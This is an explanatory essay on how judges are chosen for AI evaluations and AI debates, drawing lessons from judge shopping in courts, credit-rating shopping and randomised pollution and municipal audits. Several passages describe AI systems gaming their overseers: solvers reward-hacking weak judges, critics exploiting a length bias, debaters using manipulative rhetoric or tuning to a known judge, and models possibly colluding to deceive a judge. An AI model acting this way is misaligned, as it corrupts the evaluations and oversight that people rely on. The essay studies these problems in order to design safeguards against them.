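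Training against all three judges at once made matters worse. A fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. According to Zhou, this happens because a judge without a reference answer assesses how plausible an answer looks, and what looks plausible to one model tends to look plausible to others. Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that even answers that refused to do the task won high scores on a popular automatic benchmark.

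More agreement between judges can't show whether an improvement is real, because the judges may all share a bias, which a crossed table can't reveal. If every judge gives Larch's revised chatbot five extra points, the answers may be five points better, or they may have some feature that earns five undeserved points from every judge. The scores would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, detecting a shared error requires either outside evidence of quality or an extra assumption about how the judges err.

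Errors in the outside evidence cause a similar confusion. If the person labeling the sample makes mistakes, all the judges will seem to err on the same answers, as if they shared a bias. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two references whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact-answer check and a human label. For qualities like tone, where no ground truth exists, a gain that transfers to other judges is evidence only that several judges prefer the new version.

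## Choosing the judge of a debate between AI systems

A judge that can't check an answer may judge it more accurately after hearing the case against it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two models of similar ability argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which answer is right. Developers can also use the verdict as a training reward.

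In a simultaneous debate, both models write each round without seeing the other's argument for that round, while in a sequential debate one replies to the other and so has the last word. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask it questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not, so the judges depended on the debaters for the facts. People were better judges of these debates than AI models.

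Debate relies on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Theorists, including Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, look for protocols that would guarantee correct human judgements, for example by having the debaters break a hard problem into simpler ones. A judge with a systematic weakness threatens any such guarantee. If the truthful debater wins with probability p, the log-odds of its winning are ln(p/(1 − p)), which we can split into two parts:

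log-odds that the truthful debater wins = t + b

Here t is the advantage that telling the truth gives a debater with this judge, and b is the judge's lean towards the truthful debater for any other reason, such as the debater's style or place in the speaking order. With t = 0.85 and no lean, the truthful debater wins 70% of the time. A lean of 0.85 towards the liar reduces that to 50%, and with a larger lean lying becomes the better strategy. A debater can aim for such a lean only if it knows the judge or chose it.

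### Debaters that know their judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether debaters use what they know about a judge. They first measured four models' views on moral and other subjective questions, keeping the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with its view and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, one model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

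All four models rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge, but did so far more often when they had one. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The prompt told the models to convince the judge, so the result shows that debaters will adapt to a judge when asked to win, but not that they would do so unprompted.

It also doesn't show that adapting to the judge helps debaters win. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to stay objective and never took on the outlook described to the debaters. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they had originally believed, so switching sides to please an imaginary judge may have made them win less often.

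Haiku's leanings may have mattered more. On a given question, it picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. A debater that could predict which side Haiku would pick could have won most of its debates by choosing that side. The experiment used only one judge, so we can't tell whether those sides were easier to defend in general or whether only Haiku favoured them. In sequential debates, Haiku also favoured the second debater in all but one of the pairings.

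Training gives a debater many chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to solve maths problems with a weaker model as its judge. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. Without a critic, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%.

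The critic had a word limit in these runs. In earlier runs without one, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote increasingly long criticisms until it won almost every debate. Having an opponent did not prevent this judge overfitting. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce it unless the rules restrict the players. But their own limits, of up to 150 words, prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.

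### Rhetoric aimed at human judges

People have exploitable weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote 68 AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a particular bias: anchoring (giving too much weight to what comes first), overlooking logical fallacies, trusting jargon, or mistaking length for quality. The manipulative side was right in half of these debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

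The rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the rhetoric from one side to the other would therefore change each side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore doesn't show which kind of rhetoric works.

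Liu and colleagues told the models to use this rhetoric, so their study doesn't measure how often debaters would use it unprompted. They also kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore too high an estimate for an average attempt at manipulation, but a debater that can test its arguments on copies of its judge would do the same kind of screening.

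Speaking order may matter more than rhetoric. People named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the four stories may account for part of the gap. If the effect is real, people favor the first speaker while Haiku favors the second, so a debater due to speak last would do better with a judge like Haiku than with a human.

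### When debate helps the judge

Debate can still improve the verdicts of biased judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. For people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

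The two groups' final accuracy also differed less after debate (about 2 points) than after consultancy (about 8 points). This is encouraging for anyone worried about the choice of judge, but two judges with the same overall accuracy can still disagree about the one claim a debater cares about.

AI judges benefit less reliably from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish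 it. A single criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

A debater defending a wrong answer would benefit from a judge that doesn't check claims. It would also benefit from a weak judge, since *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that the judge's success rose with its general ability, while the debaters' ability made no difference.

The judge's prompt can matter more than the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates about obscure scientific topics raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt containing either a true or a false general belief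 about the topic. After the debates, it chose the right answer 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one, so a debater that could choose between those prompts could largely determine the verdict.

Adding judges improved accuracy for people but rarely for AI models. When small groups of people voted after a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. None of the AI voting panels improved significantly. Discussion among seven varied AI judges raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but three copies of one model became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus.

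### Who should choose the judge

AI judges often disagree about who won a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), only 38.3% of an AI jury's decisions were unanimous, so most verdicts would have depended on which juror judged alone.

Suppose two debaters, Ash and Elm, have a choice of five judges. Each debater has the right answer half the time. The percentages below are invented to show how the procedures work.

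| Judge | Ash wins when Ash is right | Ash wins when Elm is right | Ash wins overall | Right side wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 58% | 12% | 35% | 73% |
| W | 76% | 14% | 45% | 81% |
| X | 54% | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Y | 86% | 24% | 55% | 81% |
| Z | 88% | 42% | 65% | 73% |

With a random judge, Ash and Elm each win 50% of their debates, and the side that is right wins 72%. If Ash can choose the judge, it picks Z and wins 65%, leaving Elm with 35%. If Elm can choose, it picks V and wins 65%.

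The obvious remedy is to let both sides strike judges in turn until one remains, as the parties do in some arbitration cases. Ash strikes V, Elm strikes Z, Ash strikes W and Elm strikes Y. That leaves X, under which each debater wins half the time. If both debaters know their odds under each judge, the middle judge remains no matter who strikes first.

But X is the least accurate judge in the pool. Suppose X mostly rewards length. Both debaters can write long speeches, so this weakness favours neither of them, and neither has a reason to strike X. Strikes remove judges that lean towards one debater, but they can leave a judge that both can exploit. In this example, strikes reduce the correct side's share of wins from 72% to 54%.

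Other selection procedures have the same problem. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight studied two in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014). In veto-rank, which many arbitration agencies use, the parties get an odd number of names. Each party secretly vetoes just under half of them (two out of five) and ranks the rest. The name with the best combined rank among those neither party vetoed wins. In shortlisting, which they devised, one party picks just over half of the names and the other chooses one from that list. In the example, Ash would shortlist X, Y and Z, and Elm would choose X. If both sides veto and rank honestly, veto-rank also selects X, the only judge that neither side vetoes.

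De Clippel and colleagues preferred shortlisting because parties can gain from dishonest vetoes and rankings when their preferences partly overlap. A union and an employer, for example, may both want a cheap, competent arbitrator. Debaters rewarded only for winning have exactly opposed preferences, so neither gains by being dishonest if the other is honest. The experiment included this case, with students choosing among five options worth different amounts of money to each side. The middle option should always have won, but it lost 27% of the time under veto-rank and 18% under shortlisting. Among students who met this case late in the session, it lost 11% of the time under veto-rank and 13% under shortlisting. For debates, the choice between the two procedures therefore seems to matter little once the parties have had practice. The paper did not test alternating strikes.

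The timing of the strikes matters more. In the example, the debaters struck judges before they knew who would have the right answer. If they strike afterwards, and know how likely each judge is to reach a correct verdict, the right side strikes the judges least likely to do so and the wrong side strikes those most likely to. The remaining judge is W if Ash is right and Y if Elm is right, and the right side wins 76% of the time. This is slightly better than a random draw, but it could be worse with another pool of judges, because strikes leave the judge with the median chance of a correct verdict, while a random draw gives the average chance.

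The best result in this example comes when the evaluator removes bad judges first. Practice debates with known answers, argued once with each debater on the right side, would expose X. The debaters can then strike one judge each, V and Z, and the evaluator draws W or Y at random. Ash and Elm each win half the time, and the right side wins 81% of the time. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (2021) analyses this kind of procedure, in which each party has a veto and a random draw decides among the remaining options. A debater can rule out its least favoured judge without knowing anything about its opponent's preferences.

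An evaluator who wants a panel instead of a single judge can let each side strike whole panels. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) describes Flanagan's proposal for selecting juries, in which the organiser draws an odd number of juries at random and each side strikes just under half of them. If both sides strike the juries they like least, the middle one remains. Flanagan argues that the result varies less than a single random draw. But if every judge in the pool shared a weakness, every panel would have it too.

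Letting debaters strike judges also reveals who might judge them. If the judge asks no questions during the debate, the evaluator can keep the list secret until the arguments are finished. The debaters may then test the finished transcript on every judge on the list and strike those that rule against them. If the judges are consistent and three of the five favour Ash, Ash can strike the other two, and any remaining judge will rule for Ash. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of the five judges, which the evaluator could have held directly.

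Letting debaters strike judges from a list assumes that the debaters are opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Such debaters could strike the most competent judges, so the evaluator should control the list and keep the right to reject the judge that remains.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have let debaters choose their judge. Experiments have let debaters choose which side to defend, or trained them against a fixed judge, but neither shows what a free choice of judge is worth. An experiment to measure it could use questions with known answers, two debaters from different developers, and five judges whose records in practice debates are available to both debaters. It would compare five conditions:

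1. The evaluator draws a judge at random and keeps its identity secret until the arguments are finished.
2. The evaluator draws a judge at random and names it before the debate.
3. One debater chooses the judge before the debate.
4. The debaters strike judges in turn before learning which side they will defend.
5. The debaters strike judges in turn after learning their sides.

Each pair of debaters should argue every question twice, swapping sides. The evaluator would record how often the chooser wins and how often the right side wins, because strikes could even out the chooser's win rate without making the right side win more often. The difference between the first two conditions shows what debaters gain by adapting to a known judge. The judges selected in the last three conditions should also rule on the transcripts from the first condition, which the debaters wrote without knowing their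 judge, to isolate the value of choosing.

The experiment would need about 520 independent debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the 8.6 points in Liu and colleagues' study. Debates about the same question aren't independent, so the experiment should use several hundred different questions instead of repeating a few.

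## Evidence from courts, credit ratings and audits

Nobody has measured what AI debaters would gain by choosing their judge, but litigants, bond issuers and polluting factories have all had some choice over who judged them. In some cases a court or government later took that choice away, so we can compare results with and without it.

### How litigants reach a particular judge

The United States has 94 federal district courts, where most federal cases begin. Most of these courts assign judges at random, but some are split into geographical divisions and give each case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it. If a division has only one judge, a plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there.

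Patent owners chose their courts on a large scale. By 2022, one judge in Waco, Texas, was receiving almost a quarter of all US patent cases, and the district then began assigning Waco's patent cases at random among 12 judges. In Marshall, Texas, which had been popular with patent owners earlier, patent cases ended in the plaintiff's favour 78% of the time, compared with 59% nationally. The plaintiffs who filed in Marshall may have had unusually strong cases, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure how much the choice of court helped them.

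Lawsuits against government policies brought more attention to the practice, because one judge's ruling can affect the whole country. The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* (2023) urged federal courts to assign such cases at random if a party objected to a predictable judge. The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, went further with a policy announced in U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). It says courts should draw a judge from the whole district whenever a plaintiff asks to block or enforce a law or policy across a state or the country, even if no one objects. Farella Braun + Martel's *Guidance for Courts Intended to Avoid "Judge Shopping"*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Waco's patent cases had received the same remedy.

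The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) also covers a way around the policy. A plaintiff could file an ordinary case in a one-judge division, then amend the complaint to ask for a nationwide order. The guidance suggests randomly reassigning the case if the amendment comes within 30 days or before the case has made significant progress.

But the policy doesn't bind the courts, because federal law lets each district decide how to divide its work. Within weeks, the Northern District of Texas declined to adopt it. In Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US courts anti judge shopping guidelines*, the law professor Paul Gugliuzza called the policy "entirely toothless", while the former federal judge Jeremy Fogel said district courts almost always follow the Conference's guidance. There appears to be no published count of the districts that have followed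 the policy. CNN asked the chief judges of other Texas districts with one-judge divisions about their plans, but none replied, according to WHDH's *Texas federal court district rebuffs effort to curb judge shopping tactic*.

The federal court for the Northern District of Texas was still assigning cases by division in September 2026. Conservative groups have long filed there, and KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) reports that the Justice Department increasingly does too. A Senate Republican has introduced a bill against judge shopping, but the court observers in Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* expected it to change little.

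The policy could fail even if Fogel is right about most courts, because a plaintiff challenging a national policy can often file in any of several districts and needs only one that still lets it pick a judge. As with the false findings that Baumann and colleagues studied, a low average risk doesn't stop someone who is looking for an exception.

### Courts that compete, and the case for choice

Courts can also adapt to the litigants who choose them. Klerman and Reilly (2016), in *Forum Selling*, argued that some judges in the Eastern District of Texas tried to attract patent cases by adopting procedures that patent owners liked. The motive is an inference, although the procedures are on record. Judges earn no more for hearing more cases, but a busy patent court brings prestige to the judge and work to local lawyers.

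Large bankruptcies have also been concentrated in a few courts. According to the loan-market trade association LSTA, a very large share of them have gone to courts such as the Southern District of Texas, which guarantee that one of two judges will oversee a complex case. Randomly assigning one of two judges does little to prevent shopping if the company chose the court because it liked both.

The best argument for letting litigants choose is that courts differ in quality as well as leniency. A company with a complicated case may reasonably want an experienced judge who decides quickly, and a court that has to attract cases has a reason to improve. The English judge Lord Denning defended forum shopping by recommending England's courts for their quality and speed. Local judges may also know the area, and local courts may be easier for witnesses to reach, though U.S. Courts argues that this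 matters less when a ruling will apply nationwide.

The argument is weaker when one side chooses alone, because a plaintiff gains from a favourable judge whether or not the judge is good. Many contracts deal with this by naming a court before any dispute arises. If either party might end up suing the other, both have a reason to prefer a competent court to a biased one. Naming an AI judge in a contract between Larch and its customer gives less protection, because Larch already knows that its own chatbot will be the candidate and will always gain from a lenient judge.

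### What a random draw leaves in place

US immigration courts generally assign asylum cases to judges at random, but some judges grant asylum far more often than others. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared decisions on applicants of the same nationality at the same court. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. Some judges have special caseloads, such as people in detention, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points.

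A lawyer who could choose between those two judges would raise a client's chance of asylum from an average of 46.5% to 88%. Random assignment removes that advantage, but it doesn't make either judge more accurate, and the applicant's future still depends heavily on the draw. Similarly, drawing a single AI judge at random from a pool is fair to every candidate beforehand, but the score still includes that judge's offset.

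Some US states let parties have a randomly assigned judge replaced. In an Illinois civil case, each party may do this once without giving a reason, if it asks before the judge has ruled on anything substantial. The party can't choose the replacement.

The Larch example shows roughly how much such a right can raise a score. Judges A, B and C would give Larch's chatbot 70, 74 and 81. Suppose Larch knows this, draws one judge at random and may swap it once for a random draw from the other two. It would keep C, but would swap A for an average score of 77.5 and B for an average of 75.5. Its expected score is therefore (77.5 + 75.5 + 81)/3 = 78, compared with 75 without a swap and 81 with a free choice, so one swap gives Larch half the gain of choosing freely.

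The deadline limits how much the right to replace a judge is worth. If Larch knows nothing about the judges and must decide before scoring, it can only swap one unknown judge for another and gains nothing on average. If it can wait for the score, it can reject a disappointing one. In court, the opposing party usually has the same right and can use it against a judge who suits the first party too well. A company being evaluated often has no such opponent.

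### Shopping for credit ratings

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, issuers can inflate published ratings by hiding the low ones, even if every agency is honest. If issuers do this in practice, securities with only one published rating should perform worse than others with the same grade, because some of their issuers will have hidden a lower rating.

Two studies of securities built from pools of loans found this pattern. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that agencies were more likely to downgrade securities that only one agency had rated. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that among mortgage securities rated below AAA, the top grade, those with a single rating lost more than those with several. The interest rates that buyers demanded at the start predicted losses on the single-rated securities, but not on the others.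 Buyers therefore seem to have been partly aware of the problem, unlike the buyers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, who take ratings at face value.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite for a different type of security, the AAA-rated slices of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of bonds and loans. Slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Hiding low ratings can't explain this. The paper concludes that the agencies catered to issuers, with each raising its ratings above what its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

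*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two more studies that suggest the agencies' incentives affected their ratings. At one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented staff who issued the ratings. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

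A single published rating is therefore a warning sign, but a second rating is reassuring only if the two agencies aren't competing for the same customer. Readers of an AI evaluation should be similarly cautious when two evaluation companies agree and the developer hired both.

### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

Audits provide the best evidence, because in one case researchers stopped randomly selected companies from choosing their own auditors and then checked the auditors' work. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors must be certified, can lose their certification for false reports, and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

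These rules did not produce honest reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The limit of three consecutive years also did little to stop shopping, because the plant still chose the next auditor.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

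1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

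Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. They found that 29% of those auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The old system's readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The table gives the share of readings for airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

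| System | Auditors' readings | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Without the independent checks, the clustering wouldn't have proved that auditors were lying, because plants might have been spending just enough on pollution control to meet the limit. The checks ruled this out by finding that 59% of the readings under the old system were over the limit. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the checks found.

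Better auditors can't explain the whole improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firm, with the same skills, reported more violations at plants under the new system, which had changed its incentives.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator seldom closed or disconnected plants unless they were far over the limit. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the 0.21 estimate, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

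The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is strong evidence for the four changes as a package, but it can't show which mattered most or whether random assignment would have worked alone, because every plant in the new system got all four. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Randomly assigned auditors can still take a bribe or skip the measurements if nobody checks them, and a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their auditors, even when someone checks the work. The only evidence on a single component concerns the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system and to the earlier trend. That comparison isn't part of the randomised design, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

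### Randomly assigned auditors in Italy

An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Italian towns must have professional accountants audit their budgets, and these auditors also advise on spending and tax collection. Until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council chose the auditor for a three-year term and could renew it once. The national government then introduced a random draw from a public list, mainly because it was worried about towns' debts. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) studied the results in 5,603 towns.

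Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. The dates depended on appointments from years earlier, so Vannutelli could compare towns that had switched with similar towns that hadn't yet. National rules already limited auditors' pay, and neither those rules nor the auditors' duties changed. There was also no new system of checks like the one in Gujarat.

The draw leaves the mayor little room to choose. For each post, a computer draws three names in order, and the town must appoint the first eligible person who accepts. About 20% of first-drawn auditors refuse, mostly because they live too far away, and refusals have no clear connection to the state of the town's finances.

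The draw cut the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited from 31% to under 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician from 7% to 1%. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. The improvement came from collecting over 20% more property tax, not from cutting spending or raising tax rates. Towns apparently found buildings whose owners had not been paying.

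The reform changed more than the method of assignment. It ended reappointment, which had kept 57% of auditors on for a second term, and it attracted almost 14,000 new auditors to the list. Vannutelli used differences between towns to separate these effects:

- In small towns, most of the improvement came where the draw produced a new auditor. Having different people on the list therefore mattered.
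- In large towns, only auditors with municipal experience were eligible, and finances still improved. New auditors can't explain that result.
- The improvement was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term, and so could still have hoped for reappointment.
- The improvement came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

These comparisons suggest that the old auditors had been lenient partly to keep their jobs and partly because of local ties. The comparisons are less certain than the overall result, since the towns may have differed in other ways. The outcome is also less direct than in Gujarat, because a larger surplus means the town came closer to the national government's goals but doesn't show that the audit reports were more accurate.

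Drawing auditors at random prevents a mayor from choosing a friend, but may also prevent the mayor from choosing someone who knows the town's accounts. The effects were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture, but they also grew with the auditors' expertise. Vannutelli interprets this as a sign of a trade-off between bias and information. Italy addressed this by requiring auditors to have more experience to enter the draw for larger towns. In 2019, however, large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit board.

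### What carries over to AI judges

Auditors in Gujarat had reason to be lenient because a satisfied plant might hire them again. An AI judge has no such incentive, and the same model with the same prompt will mark just as strictly no matter who pays for it. Random assignment may have made the auditors stricter. It won't do that to an AI judge, though it can stop a developer from picking a lenient one. The 80% fall in false readings therefore doesn't predict how much random assignment would improve AI evaluation.

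A company that sells evaluations depends on repeat business, so the measures used in Gujarat (random assignment, central payment and independent checks) could help keep it honest.

Evaluators can also rerun AI judges as often as they like, which makes bias easier to measure. Researchers who study asylum judges have to compare caseloads, because nobody can try the same case before 20 judges. An evaluator can give 20 AI judges the same answers and recheck every score instead of 20% of them. But a developer can also do this privately before deciding which judge to name.

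A recheck is only as reliable as the second measurement. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with standard equipment. A second AI judge may share the first one's errors, so questions with known answers or careful human labels are a closer equivalent to the colleges' measurements.

Readers can also look for clustering like that in Gujarat. If many companies report scores just above a customer's pass mark, some may have shopped for a judge or tuned their product to one, or they may have stopped improving the product once it passed. A customer can find out which by rescoring the same answers with other judges and checking a sample against ground truth.

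The federal courts' rule on amended cases also has an equivalent in AI evaluation. A developer might draw a judge for a test with a pass mark, discover that the judge is strict but ranks its model first, and then publish the ranking instead of the pass-or-fail result. To prevent this, the evaluator should have the developer state its claim before the draw, and draw a new judge if the claim changes.

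## Assigning judges by random draw, rotation or panel

Courts and regulators that stop people from choosing their judge usually draw one at random. AI judges allow two more methods, because they are cheap and can handle any workload. In a rotation, the judges take turns, so each scores an equal share of the answers. In a panel, every judge scores every answer, and the evaluator averages the scores or counts the votes.

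The three methods give the same score on average. Judges A, B and C would give Larch's chatbot 70, 74 and 81, so its expected score is 75 under any of the methods, compared with 81 if Larch could choose the judge. The methods differ in how far a single result can be from 75, how much they cost, and how easily a developer can find out which judges will score its chatbot.

### How much noise each method leaves

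Zhu and colleagues used their MT-Bench scores to compare the methods. They divided the variance of a model's score (the square of its standard deviation) into parts. One part comes from the choice of questions and is the same for every method. The other three are:

- v_a, how much the model's answers to the same question vary in quality
- v_j, how far apart the judges' offsets are for this model
- v_e, everything else, such as a judge's taste for one particular answer

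Suppose an evaluator has n questions and K judges, and can make B judge calls per question. The table gives the variance under each method, excluding the part due to the choice of questions. The third column applies the formulas to GPT-5.2, with 80 questions, five judges and five calls per question. The last column comes from 5,000 simulated tests of all five models with the same number of calls.

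| Method | Variance | Standard deviation for GPT-5.2 | Top model differs from the full panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random judge throughout | v_j + (v_a + v_e)/(nB) | 0.58 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | (v_j + v_a + v_e)/(nB) | 0.049 | 33% |
| All judges on each answer | (K × v_a + v_e)/(nB) | 0.049 | 27% |
| Rotation | (v_a + v_e)/(nB) | 0.040 | 20% |

Adding answers doesn't shrink v_j when one judge scores them all. Drawing a judge at random for each answer turns the offsets into noise, which averages out over the 400 judge calls along with the other noise.

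A panel removes v_j because the offsets of the whole pool add up to zero. But it uses five calls per answer, so the same number of calls covers one answer per question instead of five, which multiplies v_a by K. Rotation also removes v_j, because each judge scores the same number of answers, and it uses only one call per answer.

A panel therefore beats a random draw only if v_j is more than K − 1 times v_a. The panel narrowly beat the random draw for GPT-5.2, but not for Llama 3.3, whose answers varied more. Rotation was at least as good as both methods for every model, and it requires no more scores than a single judge would give. With one answer to each of 80 questions, each of the five judges scores 16. If the answers don't divide evenly, a few judges score one extra, which hardly matters in a test of normal length.

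A larger call budget helps every method except the single judge, and rotation improves the most in relative terms. With 50 calls per question, rotation put the wrong model first in 0.2% of the simulated tests, a panel in 2.5%, a random draw in 6.7% and a single judge in about half. On MindEval, where the models were further apart, a single judge put the wrong model first 20% of the time and the other three methods never did. A model counts as wrong here if it differs from the full panel's choice, so these rates measure how well each method reproduces the panel's ranking, not whether that ranking is accurate.

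Rotation works well when a test's result is an average of the verdicts. When each verdict matters by itself, such as whether a particular answer gave dangerous help, a panel is worth the extra cost because rotation leaves each verdict to a single judge.

### Keeping the schedule secret

These formulas assume that a judge's offset is the same whether or not the candidate knows who will judge it. A predictable rotation breaks that assumption. If judge A scores questions 1, 4 and 7, judge B scores 2, 5 and 8, and the questions are public, Larch can answer each question in the style its judge scores highly. It then gains as much from tuning as it would with one known judge.

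Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions before the rotation starts so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic. Without shuffling, if a test alternates between income tax and sales tax questions and there are two judges, one judge will see all the income tax questions. Shuffling doesn't keep the schedule secret, though, if the evaluator publishes the seed, the number from which a computer generates the shuffle.

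The simplest protection is to collect all the answers before drawing the schedule. If the test has to run over several days, the evaluator should keep both the seed and the scores secret until the last answer is in. A developer that sees scores question by question can often work out which judge is lenient.

When the test compares several candidates, they should all get the same judge on the same question, so that leniency cancels out.

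### One draw for each question or one for each submission

"Randomly assigned judge" can mean one draw for the whole submission or a new draw for every question. Suppose Larch has to reach 78 on a test of 300 questions. With one draw for the submission, it scores 70, 74 or 81 with equal probability, so it passes one time in three, although its average over the three judges is 75. With a draw for each question, the differences between judges mostly average out, adding a standard deviation of 4.5/√300, or about 0.26 points, to its score. Larch then has practically no chance of reaching 78 through luck with the judges.

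The lottery can also hurt a candidate that deserves to pass. With a pass mark of 72, Larch would fail whenever it drew judge A. Candidates just below a pass mark therefore have reason to prefer one draw for the whole submission, while those just above it have reason to prefer a draw for each question.

Some tests need a single randomly drawn judge throughout, for instance to follow a whole debate or read a long project from start to finish. The evaluator can then reduce the effect of the draw by having the same judge score a reference model and setting the pass mark relative to that score.

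### How much a random draw reduces the gain from tuning

Suppose a developer tunes its candidate to one judge and gains g points with that judge and t × g points with every other. If the evaluator draws one of K judges, the developer meets the judge it prepared for with probability 1/K. Its expected gain is

g × (1/K + (1 − 1/K) × t)

The same expression equals g × (t + (1 − t)/K), where g × t is the part of the gain that other judges also reward and g × (1 − t) is the part that only one judge rewards. A random draw divides only the second part by K.

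| Judges in the pool (K) | Share of g left if t = 0 | If t = 0.4 | If t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 85% |
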